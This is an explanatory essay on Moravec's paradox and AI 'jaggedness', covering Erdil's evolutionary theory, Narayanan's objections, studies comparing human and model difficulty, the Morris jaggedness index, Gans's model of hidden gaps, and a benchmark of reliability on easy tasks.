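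Comparing data works less well for movement. Robots have few recordings to learn from, which may partly explain why they lag behind children, however good their algorithms are.

### Old skills that mattered for survival

According to Erdil, the brain's algorithms should be best for skills that are old and for which getting better made a large difference to survival and reproduction. The skills must be old because natural selection is slow. Even when laboratory bacteria are under strong pressure from an antibiotic, the resistant ones can take hundreds of generations to predominate.

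Vision and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is valuable but too new. Communication is old, but Erdil thinks it came under little selection pressure until human culture began to develop quickly, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. He also grants that the extra time would have made no difference if evolution had found the best possible design for a skill early on.

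Erdil suggests that we can recognise the skills evolution has improved most by how little people differ in them. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they think chess is harder than language and language harder than controlling muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. Machines have progressed in the order he would expect. They beat the world chess champion in 1997 and became fluent in conversation in the early 2020s, but they still can't use their hands as well as people do.

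From this he derives the rule of thumb that the more the best people at a task outperform typical people with equal training, the earlier AI should be able to do it.

In comments on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's article, one reader objected that people also differ enormously in physical skill, as Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players show. Another replied that evolution selected for walking and running, not gymnastics. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, which is 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think still would not beat a champion.

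The reply is not entirely convincing, because it uses time as the measure for running but winning as the measure for chess. If both are judged by who wins, an ordinary person loses to the champion almost every time in either one. Without a common scale, it is hard to say in which skills people differ more. It is also hard to compare the skills at equal levels of training, since nearly everyone has walked for thousands of hours and few people have studied chess for that long.

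Object recognition is a more serious problem for the theory. This ability is old and valuable, yet neural networks matched people at sorting photographs in 2015, years before they could hold a conversation. Erdil can answer that a large amount of data makes up for a worse algorithm, and the 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train the networks support him. But the more this answer relies on data, the smaller a part evolution plays in the explanation.

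### The forecast after two years

Erdil expected AI to partly or fully automate four kinds of work before the rest: the abstract side of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected automation to come later for jobs that depend heavily on perception and movement, such as car repair, plumbing and surgery.

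He was clearly right about mathematics. Less than two years later, AI systems were proving theorems such as VP ≠ VNP, which had been open for decades.

AI has also improved quickly at software engineering. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the best model in early 2025 had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Later estimates suggest that the figure doubles about every six months. But models still fall short on many programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes about 100 tasks that experts set in codebases unfamiliar to the models. On the median task, seven models averaged 46.2%. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both got full marks on only four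 tasks.

Art is harder to score, because quality is partly a matter of taste. The forecast was also less daring than it looks, since companies were already selling image and music generators when he made it.

He expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly for legal and social reasons. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business cases, and the best scored about 88%. Answering questions about a company is much easier than running one, so this part of the forecast is still undecided.

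The prediction about physical work has held. The robots described in the previous section finished about half of their household tasks in demonstrations, and they are a long way from replacing a plumber.

Erdil got the order largely right, which is some evidence for the theory, but not strong evidence. Models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming in December 2024, so a forecaster who knew nothing about evolution might have written much the same list by extending recent trends.

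Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the theory to the whole American economy. Three AI models rated about 19,000 job tasks on four properties: how much people differ in performing them, how much digital data exists about them, how much they rely on know-how that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for them. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. These ratings follow from the theory and don't show which jobs AI has taken over. Schaal also notes that the models' instructions gave software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, which may have raised the ratings for programming.

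### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan's main complaint is that AI researchers and speakers in popular talks repeat the paradox as fact, although he found that nobody had tested it. To test it, researchers would have to take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results.

They have a collection of striking examples, and he thinks the way they choose examples produces the pattern. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers deal with thousands of these, and nobody remarks on it. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs, reading undeciphered ancient scripts or building a shell of solar collectors around a star. Researchers make no progress on these and mostly leave them alone. Researchers do care about playing football,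 because people show that it is possible and machines can't yet do it, and about searching the web, because it is useful and machines do it far better than people.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of machine reasoning were programs like STRIPS, which planned Shakey's movements. These programs worked only in closed domains, where the rules are fully specified, as in chess. In open domains such as law or scientific research, reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves describe as hard for machines. So reasoning was never easy for AI in general. IBM's Watson, for example, did very well in narrow demonstrations and then disappointed in real use. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

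He proposes two limits unrelated to biology. The first is the feedback available to a program, which can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won, but can't be told immediately and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. The second is existing knowledge, since medical reasoning can't go far beyond what is known in medicine.

Narayanan thinks the paradox has misled people into believing that superhuman reasoning is imminent and that robotics is safely distant, when a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision did in 2012. He would rather governments prepare for technologies that already work, since these spread slowly enough to leave time to prepare. Factories, for example, took 40 years to switch from steam to electric power.

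### How the choice of examples can reverse a correlation

A made-up set of 1,000 tasks shows how much it can matter which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose that people and AI usually find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard, but that researchers discuss only a few of those tasks.

| | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people and for AI | 400 | 20 |
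| Hard for people and for AI | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 100 | 100 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that the two kinds of difficulty always match, and −1 that they are always opposite. If there are *m* tasks in each group where they match and *n* in each group where they don't, the standard formula for two yes-or-no properties simplifies to

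correlation = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n*).

For all 1,000 tasks, this is (400 − 100) / (400 + 100) = +0.6. For the 240 that researchers discuss, it is (20 − 100) / (20 + 100) = −0.67. Counting only the discussed tasks makes a fairly strong agreement look like a strong opposition, even though no task has become easier or harder.

The example shows that selection could have created the paradox, not that it did. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they may not exist, since judging the brightness of a picture could count as one task or as a million, one for each picture. Adding enough tasks that are easy for both people and AI to the 240 would raise the correlation from −0.67 to almost +0.17. So nobody can draw Narayanan's chart of all possible tasks. But researchers can choose a set of tasks for reasons unrelated to how well AI does on them, and compare people and models on that set.

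Some of his "hard for both" examples are also doubtful. He includes NP-complete problems, for which computer scientists expect never to find a method that is both fast and exact in every case. Planning the shortest delivery round is closely related to these problems, but the versions that come up in practice are hard for people and easy for machines. Software regularly plans rounds with hundreds of stops that are the shortest possible or close to it, which no person could do.

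### People and models on the same questions

Researchers had begun to compare the two kinds of difficulty before Narayanan wrote, though not across a broad sample of tasks. The strongest agreement comes from software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' successes and failures alone, and those estimates tracked the logarithm of human time almost as well.

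Even within software, the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. They also mention weak relationships in METR's own study of video tasks and in a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economic work. All of METR's software tasks could be scored automatically, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out, so they come from the kind of work where AI training is most effective.

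People and AI models show moderate to strong agreement on which logic puzzles are harder. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard individual puzzles were for people and for models within five families, including mazes, sudoku and minesweeper. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for a GPT model, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models' correlations with one another were no higher, ranging from 0.60 to 0.72, with Claude and Gemini at 0.72.

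People and models also seem to work harder on the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko timed people on seven types of problem and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on puzzles about transforming coloured grids. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's times and the model's token counts averaged 0.57 among problems of one type and was 0.97 between the seven types. The second figure is based on only seven data points, and a model may work hard on a problem and still get it right, so effort is not a direct measure of failure.

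Critics have suggested that the models have merely learned to write at length. Longer questions could also explain part of the agreement, since they take anyone more time to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of a question correlated at 0.67 with the time people spent on it. But one model's token counts still clearly tracked human thinking time after the researchers allowed for length. Hu and Wang found a more detailed match that a general habit of writing at length would not easily explain. Carrying makes people noticeably slower at sums written in digits, but not reliably slower at sums written in words, and the larger of their two models showed the same difference.

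Results from school tests are much less consistent. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on one set of reading questions, but negative correlations on some history questions for ten-year-olds. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes that the order of difficulty is often much the same for models as for humans, but that this depends heavily on the subject and the test. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of research on marking pupils' short answers, found little connection between the questions on which human markers disagreed and those that models marked badly.

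Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, had the most data, with results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They mostly found little or no correlation between difficulty for models and human measures of difficulty. But those measures were things like school grade, expert ratings and answer length, not how often people got the questions wrong. A question with a long answer isn't always hard, so this is weaker evidence of a real difference between models and people than the number of models suggests.

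Some evidence suggests that the order of difficulty for models becomes more like the order for people as models improve. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. Larger models matched people more closely in which sentences they found hard. The study of school tests found no such effect of model size.

The results that look most like Moravec's paradox come from tasks people almost never fail. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) is the closest to a direct test. It sorted abilities by the stage of childhood at which they appear. People did well on all of them. Models did poorly on the earliest abilities but well on the later ones, sometimes better than people. However, the order in which abilities appear in childhood is only a rough guide to the order in which they evolved, and the models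 it tested are now old.

*CogToM* (2026) found something similar in questions about what other people know, want or perceive. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. On a few tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, but the models' average accuracy ranged from 30% to 80% and was lowest on questions about perception.

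Everyday computer work shows the same imbalance. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five AI models on 108 tasks, which they attempted by looking at screenshots and operating the computer. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models. But of those that would take under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the models, and 44.4% were hard. One booking task included an advertisement that moved around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but a model clicks where it was in the last screenshot.

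Taken literally, the paradox is wrong, since none of these comparisons found that tasks in general get easier for AI as they get harder for people. The same items within one kind of task are usually hard for both, but this agreement often disappears between different kinds of task, as it did in the eighteen exams of the first section. Some perceptual tasks that people find trivial are very hard for models.

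This is roughly what Erdil's theory predicts. He thinks that brains and neural networks work on similar principles, so the same tasks should be hard for both, but that natural selection hides this similarity by improving people's abilities more at some tasks than others. Evolution helps a person about equally with every maze, so a bigger maze is harder for people and models alike. It helps much more with mazes than with algebra, so how hard people find each one tells us little about which is harder for a machine. But childhood practice would have the same effect. People spend years looking at things and far less time on algebra, and we can't tell from the correlations whether their advantage comes from evolution or practice.

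### Evolution or easy checking?

Erdil's theory predicts that machines will master mathematics early, because it is new in evolutionary terms. Narayanan's emphasis on feedback leads to the same prediction, because a program can check a proof. Mathematics therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would be a skill that is old but easy to check, or new but hard to check.

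Robots can already run, but many still can't reliably pick up a glass of water. If a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it is to copy, running should have been harder, because animals walked and ran long before any of them had hands like ours. Feedback seems to matter more here. Running is easy to check in a simulator, where a program can tell at once whether a robot has fallen over. However, running over a flat floor is only a small part of what an animal's legs can do.

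Business judgement is recent in evolutionary terms, but it is hard to check. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, models got full marks on well-defined explanation and calculation, and their lowest average, 70.9%, on identifying business opportunities. This fits Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains, though 70.9% is not a very low score. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a clearer weakness. Given the same information about possible advances in AI research, people answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, little better than guessing. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

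One of Narayanan's categories has also changed. In January 2026, he listed undeciphered scripts among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI. That autumn, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, as AFP (2026) reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

A cipher usually hides a language that scholars know, so a solver can recognise the right key because it turns the text into readable French or Latin. An undeciphered ancient script may record an unknown language in a few short inscriptions, so solvers have no such test. Narayanan's own example therefore still stands, and the difference supports his point about feedback. But until November, VP ≠ VNP was also among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI. Some tasks in that group are hard for AI only for now, and removing them makes the correlation between human and machine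 difficulty less positive than he supposed.

His suspicion that reasoning can't exist apart from older abilities has less support. Moravec shared it, since he thought reasoning works only with the support of perception and movement. Yet Claude Fable 5 does well on tests of reasoning and programming, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it couldn't correctly count the separate regions in any of the five pictures they showed it. Models may get some of the support of perception and movement indirectly, from text written by people who can see and move, but they evidently don't need to see well themselves to reason about mathematics.

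## What does "jagged" mean, and how is it measured?

Moravec expected machines to be weak at perception and movement. The comparisons in the previous section support the looser claim that, across different kinds of task, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Researchers call an AI system "jagged" when its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern, and jaggedness is the size of that departure. The word entered the debate through a 2023 experiment on management consultants, and in January 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a formula for measuring jaggedness.

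### Consultants with and without GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in September 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how AI affects professional work. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work either without AI or with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some of those with GPT-4 also got brief training in how to use it.

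One group of consultants did 18 small tasks for a fictional shoe company, such as thinking up new products and writing persuasively about them. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Their work was also about 40% better according to the 2023 version of the study, or about 32% better according to the version published in a journal in 2026.

The researchers gave the other consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those using AI.

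The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19 points don't show how common such tasks are in consulting. The figure also measures the performance of people using AI, not AI alone. The consultants could have ignored GPT-4's advice, and many would have done better if they had. Although they were professionals working in their own field, they often couldn't tell that this problem was unsuitable for the tool.

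Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem about equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) notes that there was almost no rigorous field evidence of AI's effect on professional work at the time, which helps explain why the phrase caught on.

### From a frontier to an intelligence

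In July 2024, Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on X that listed some of their odder mistakes. One leading model ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Others made senseless moves at noughts and crosses, and ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Karpathy wrote that models able to identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped.

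He did not think these problems were fundamental. He thought the models mainly lacked knowledge of their own abilities, and that better methods in the later stages of training could supply it. His position was close to the uneven-profile view.

O'Toole (2026) traced the expression's origin in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Three minutes after Karpathy's post appeared, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to the study. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole concluded that the study probably inspired the expression, which seems right.

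In 2025 the term spread to the heads of AI companies. In June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the field was in a phase of "artificial jagged intelligence", with dramatic progress and some things that still didn't work well. In his December review of the year, reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy wrote that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than growing animals, because models come to exist in almost entirely different ways from animals.

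Some writers now also use the term more loosely, calling a model jagged when it answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. A model could be unreliable in this way on a single task even if its average scores followed the human pattern exactly.

### Uneven in no particular direction

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner explains the idea with a diagram adapted from one of Mollick's. A dashed line marks tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The AI's frontier, a ragged line, crosses it repeatedly, so some of those tasks are well within the AI's reach, some are borderline and others are beyond it.

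Moravec's paradox adds that the frontier should reach far out for formal reasoning and fall short for perception and movement. A user could then predict a machine's strengths and weaknesses by reversing the human order of difficulty. Jaggedness implies only that the human order is a poor guide. The paradox therefore implies a clearly negative correlation between human and machine difficulty, while jaggedness implies one near zero, like those from the eighteen exams in the first section.

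Jagged results can therefore turn up within a single subject, where Moravec's paradox predicts nothing. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes two problems he gave to GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of OpenAI's 2025 model. One, which he sets for first-year students, is to prove that any *n* + 1 whole numbers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include two with no common factor greater than 1.

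The model usually sorted the numbers into pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2*n* + 1 left over. Neighbouring numbers never share a factor, so the proof is complete if both numbers in a pair are chosen. But there are *n* + 1 groups for *n* + 1 numbers, so the choice might include just one from each. The model's attempts then either omitted the leftover number or relied on the false claim that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one, although 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. The only change needed is to leave out 1 instead of 2*n* + 1. If 1 is chosen, it shares no factor with any other number. If it isn't, all *n* + 1 numbers come from *n* pairs, so two of them must be neighbours. The model never finished the proof in dozens of tries.

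The other problem asks what share of prime numbers have the form *x*² + 3*y*². A student would need years of university courses to solve it. The same model correctly answered that half of them do, and outlined a proof. Vatter can't imagine a person who knew enough for the second problem making those mistakes on the first. The slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 usually solved the first problem, but only after writing much the same flawed proof, noticing the flaw and starting again.

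### The jaggedness index

Jaggedness doesn't predict which kinds of tasks a model will fail, so almost any odd failure can count as an example of it. The idea becomes more useful if researchers can measure how jagged a model is and compare it with another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this.

They begin by converting each of a model's scores into a distance from the human average. If the model scores *x* on a task, people average *μ*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores, which measures how widely they spread around that average, then the distance is

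*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A *z* of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. Some tasks would give enormous values, or infinite ones if no person can do them at all, so the researchers clip *z* at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped values over all *N* tasks:

*J* = √( Σ(*z* − mean *z*)² / *N* ).

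*J* measures only how much a model's distances from human performance differ across tasks. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above people at everything, and also for one that is equally far below them.

For example, Morris and colleagues compare two Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about coloured grids.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
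|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| *z* in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the standard deviation is half the difference between the values. It is (1.99 − (−1.02)) / 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the test where the older model was weak.

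Two tasks can't establish that Gemini became smoother overall, and the researchers offer the numbers only to show the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also already close to the maximum mathematics score. A perfect 15 would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the average, so the model could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics, compared with 2.59 in visual reasoning. Successful models were therefore almost bound to look smoother on this pair of tests. Even a model with full marks on both would have a *J* of 0.47, just because of how people's scores are spread.

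Clipping causes a similar problem. Suppose a model is 6 standard deviations above people at one task and 0.5 above them at another. Its *J* is 2.75 without clipping but 1.25 with a limit of 3, so more than half of the measured unevenness disappears. Clipping can also reverse a trend. If a model's scores went from 3 and 0 to 10 and 1, the gap between them would triple, yet the clipped index would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. This matters for mathematics in particular, where AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Morris and colleagues recognise that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the top 1 in 1,000 people, or using a measure based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

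The index depends just as much on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from contestants who were already good at mathematics, and the visual average comes from a much less select group. If the same mathematics answers were compared with those of ordinary adults, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

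The choice of tasks also affects *J*. One mathematics test at 2 and one visual test at −1 give a *J* of 1.5. With nine mathematics tests at 2 instead of one, *J* falls to 0.9. The researchers discuss three ways to choose tasks: by mental abilities, by practical skills, or by what people actually use AI for. Practical skills are the easiest for a buyer to interpret, but there are too many of them. One European catalogue of occupations lists about 14,000.

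### A profile in ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had already built a list of mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test for AGI is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory puts a single general factor at the top, which accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones.

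Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and adapted human tests to measure them. A total of 100 would mean AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
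| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. Conversations don't change the model, though the software around it can save notes and add them to later conversations.

These numbers aren't a jaggedness index, because they don't account for how much people vary. Still, they show more of GPT-5's strengths and weaknesses than the two tests showed of Gemini's. They also limit how high a peak can appear, because an educated adult's level in mathematics already earns full marks.

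Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another, which often isn't true at work. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. With the researchers' help, the model did about 12 years' worth of work in two days, and more accurately than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Those failings caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

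The definition is stricter than the total suggests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it requires parity with an educated adult across the whole profile, so one deep gap is enough to fail. The paper also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also limited their ten abilities to what a system can do without a body. That is reasonable for judging a chatbot, but it leaves out most of the skills that Moravec's paradox is about. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory, which include touch, smell, awareness of one's own movements, and physical coordination. A profile with all 16 would probably look more jagged.

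### Why users can't see the gaps

A published profile might show users that a model has a poor memory, but it would not have helped the consultants spot the brand problem, which looked like the rest of their work. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model to explain why such gaps are so harmful and so hard to find.

Imagine every task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random. Anywhere else it has to estimate from the nearest known point on each side. The true answers wander unpredictably between those points, so the estimate gets worse towards the middle of a gap. If a task is at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is

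*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

In the middle of a gap 8 units long, this is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. In the middle of a gap 2 units long, it is 0.5. The average error over a whole gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans then compares the AI to a bridge, where the pylons are the answers it knows. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

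0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If anything over 6 metres is too risky, the engineer would approve the bridge, but the walker should refuse to cross it. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into one. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap a user lands in is on average twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error doubles too. A benchmark can fail to measure this if most of its questions come from areas where the AI has plenty of training material.

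The value of using the AI depends on how much error the user can tolerate, which Gans calls *q*. A correct answer is worth 1, and an answer with some error is worth 1 − error / *q*. On the bridge, with *q* = 1, a user who can't see the pylons and relies on the AI for everything gets an average of 1 − 6.8 / 6 = −0.13 per task, and would do better without the AI. A user who can see them, and relies on the AI only over the short spans, gets an average of 0.2 × (1 − 2 / 6) = 0.13. The AI is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing when to trust it.

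People can learn this from experience, but Gans argues that they learn it slowly. Real tasks differ in many ways at once, so a success or failure on one task is evidence only about the few tasks that closely resemble it.

Improving an AI doesn't by itself solve the problem. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average error halves, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. His conclusion assumes, though, that new knowledge leaves the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. If developers find and fill the longest gaps first, coverage becomes more even as well as denser. Gans treats this work as a separate investment from making models bigger, and how much of it developers manage affects whether profiles even out over time.

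This theory describes how users experience jagged systems. He does not fit it to any particular system, but it matches the consultant experiment well. GPT-4 helped on average across 18 ordinary tasks, and the consultants who would have benefited on those tasks had no sign that the brand problem lay over a long span.

### Are people jagged too?

No one is equally good at everything, and a brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at chess. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with groups of people instead of individuals. They also acknowledge that the concept is anthropocentric, since a model counts as jagged only because its strengths differ from ours. Judged against a model's abilities, people would be jagged, because they can discuss a novel but need hours to read it.

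For a rough comparison with people, suppose their results on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is plausible for tests of mental ability. About 7% of people would then have a *J* of at least 0.91, Gemini 3 Pro's figure, and about 0.3% would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. A *J* for one model means little unless we know what *J* is normal for individual people on the same tasks.

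Vatter answers this objection well by arguing that human unevenness has a predictable shape. Like Karpathy, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems reason, stresses in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that similar skills tend to go together in people but not in AI. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, adds that people are jagged relative to one another, but AI may be jagged in an alien way that institutions aren't built to handle. An employer can infer much more about an accountant than about a model from the same professional exam result.

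The index doesn't capture this difference because it measures how large the unevenness is, not how predictable it is. A person who is good at everything involving numbers and poor at everything involving words could have the same *J* as a model whose strengths and weaknesses follow no visible pattern, but only the model would keep surprising the people who work with it. To capture predictability, researchers would also need to measure how well performance on one task predicts performance on another that people consider similar.

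Mitchell also questions whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine. A bar exam is designed for candidates who haven't memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. A model that has may score many standard deviations above the human average and still lack the skills of a lawyer with that score. Part of the jaggedness would then come from the tests, because what looks like unusually strong legal ability may only be memory.

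It is possible to measure difficulty without using people's scores. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does so for problems that ask for the next items in a sequence. One begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". He defines a problem's difficulty as the smallest possible value of

bits needed to state a rule + log₂(steps needed to carry it out).

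A rule needs few bits if a small reference model assigns a high probability to its wording, given the start of the sequence. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles how much searching it could take to find the answer.

He gave the problems to twelve models and found a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. So on this scale the models generally fail more often on harder problems, as one would expect of people. But the scale still reflects human influence, because the reference model learned from human writing which rules are likely. It also covers only one family of problems, in which the solver has to find a hidden pattern. Nobody has yet put reading a clock, proving a theorem and washing a pan on a common scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well people do them.

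## How reliably do current models do easy tasks?

The jaggedness index uses average scores, which don't show whether a model that answers 97% of easy questions correctly makes mistakes at random or fails the same few questions repeatedly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that helps distinguish these cases by having every model answer the same easy questions, and close variants of them, several times. The best models were nearly always right on a single try, but on average they got at least one answer wrong in about one in seven groups of related questions.

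### Right once or right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, distinguish a model's capability ceiling from its reliability floor. The ceiling is what a model can do on at least one of several tries, and the floor is what it does correctly on every try and every close variant of a task. The two differ because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. One success in many tries is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, but a company that wants software to process invoices overnight needs a high floor.

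The exam has 544 short questions, 316 with a picture and 228 in text only. One picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in the foreground that have no steam. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded this collection to 500 trial questions and sorted them into 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects or rearranging symbols according to a rule. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, so that no model could have been trained on them. Each seed had to test only one ability, be easy to explain, be solvable without expertise, and be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In May and June 2026, five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered each candidate question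 four times, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

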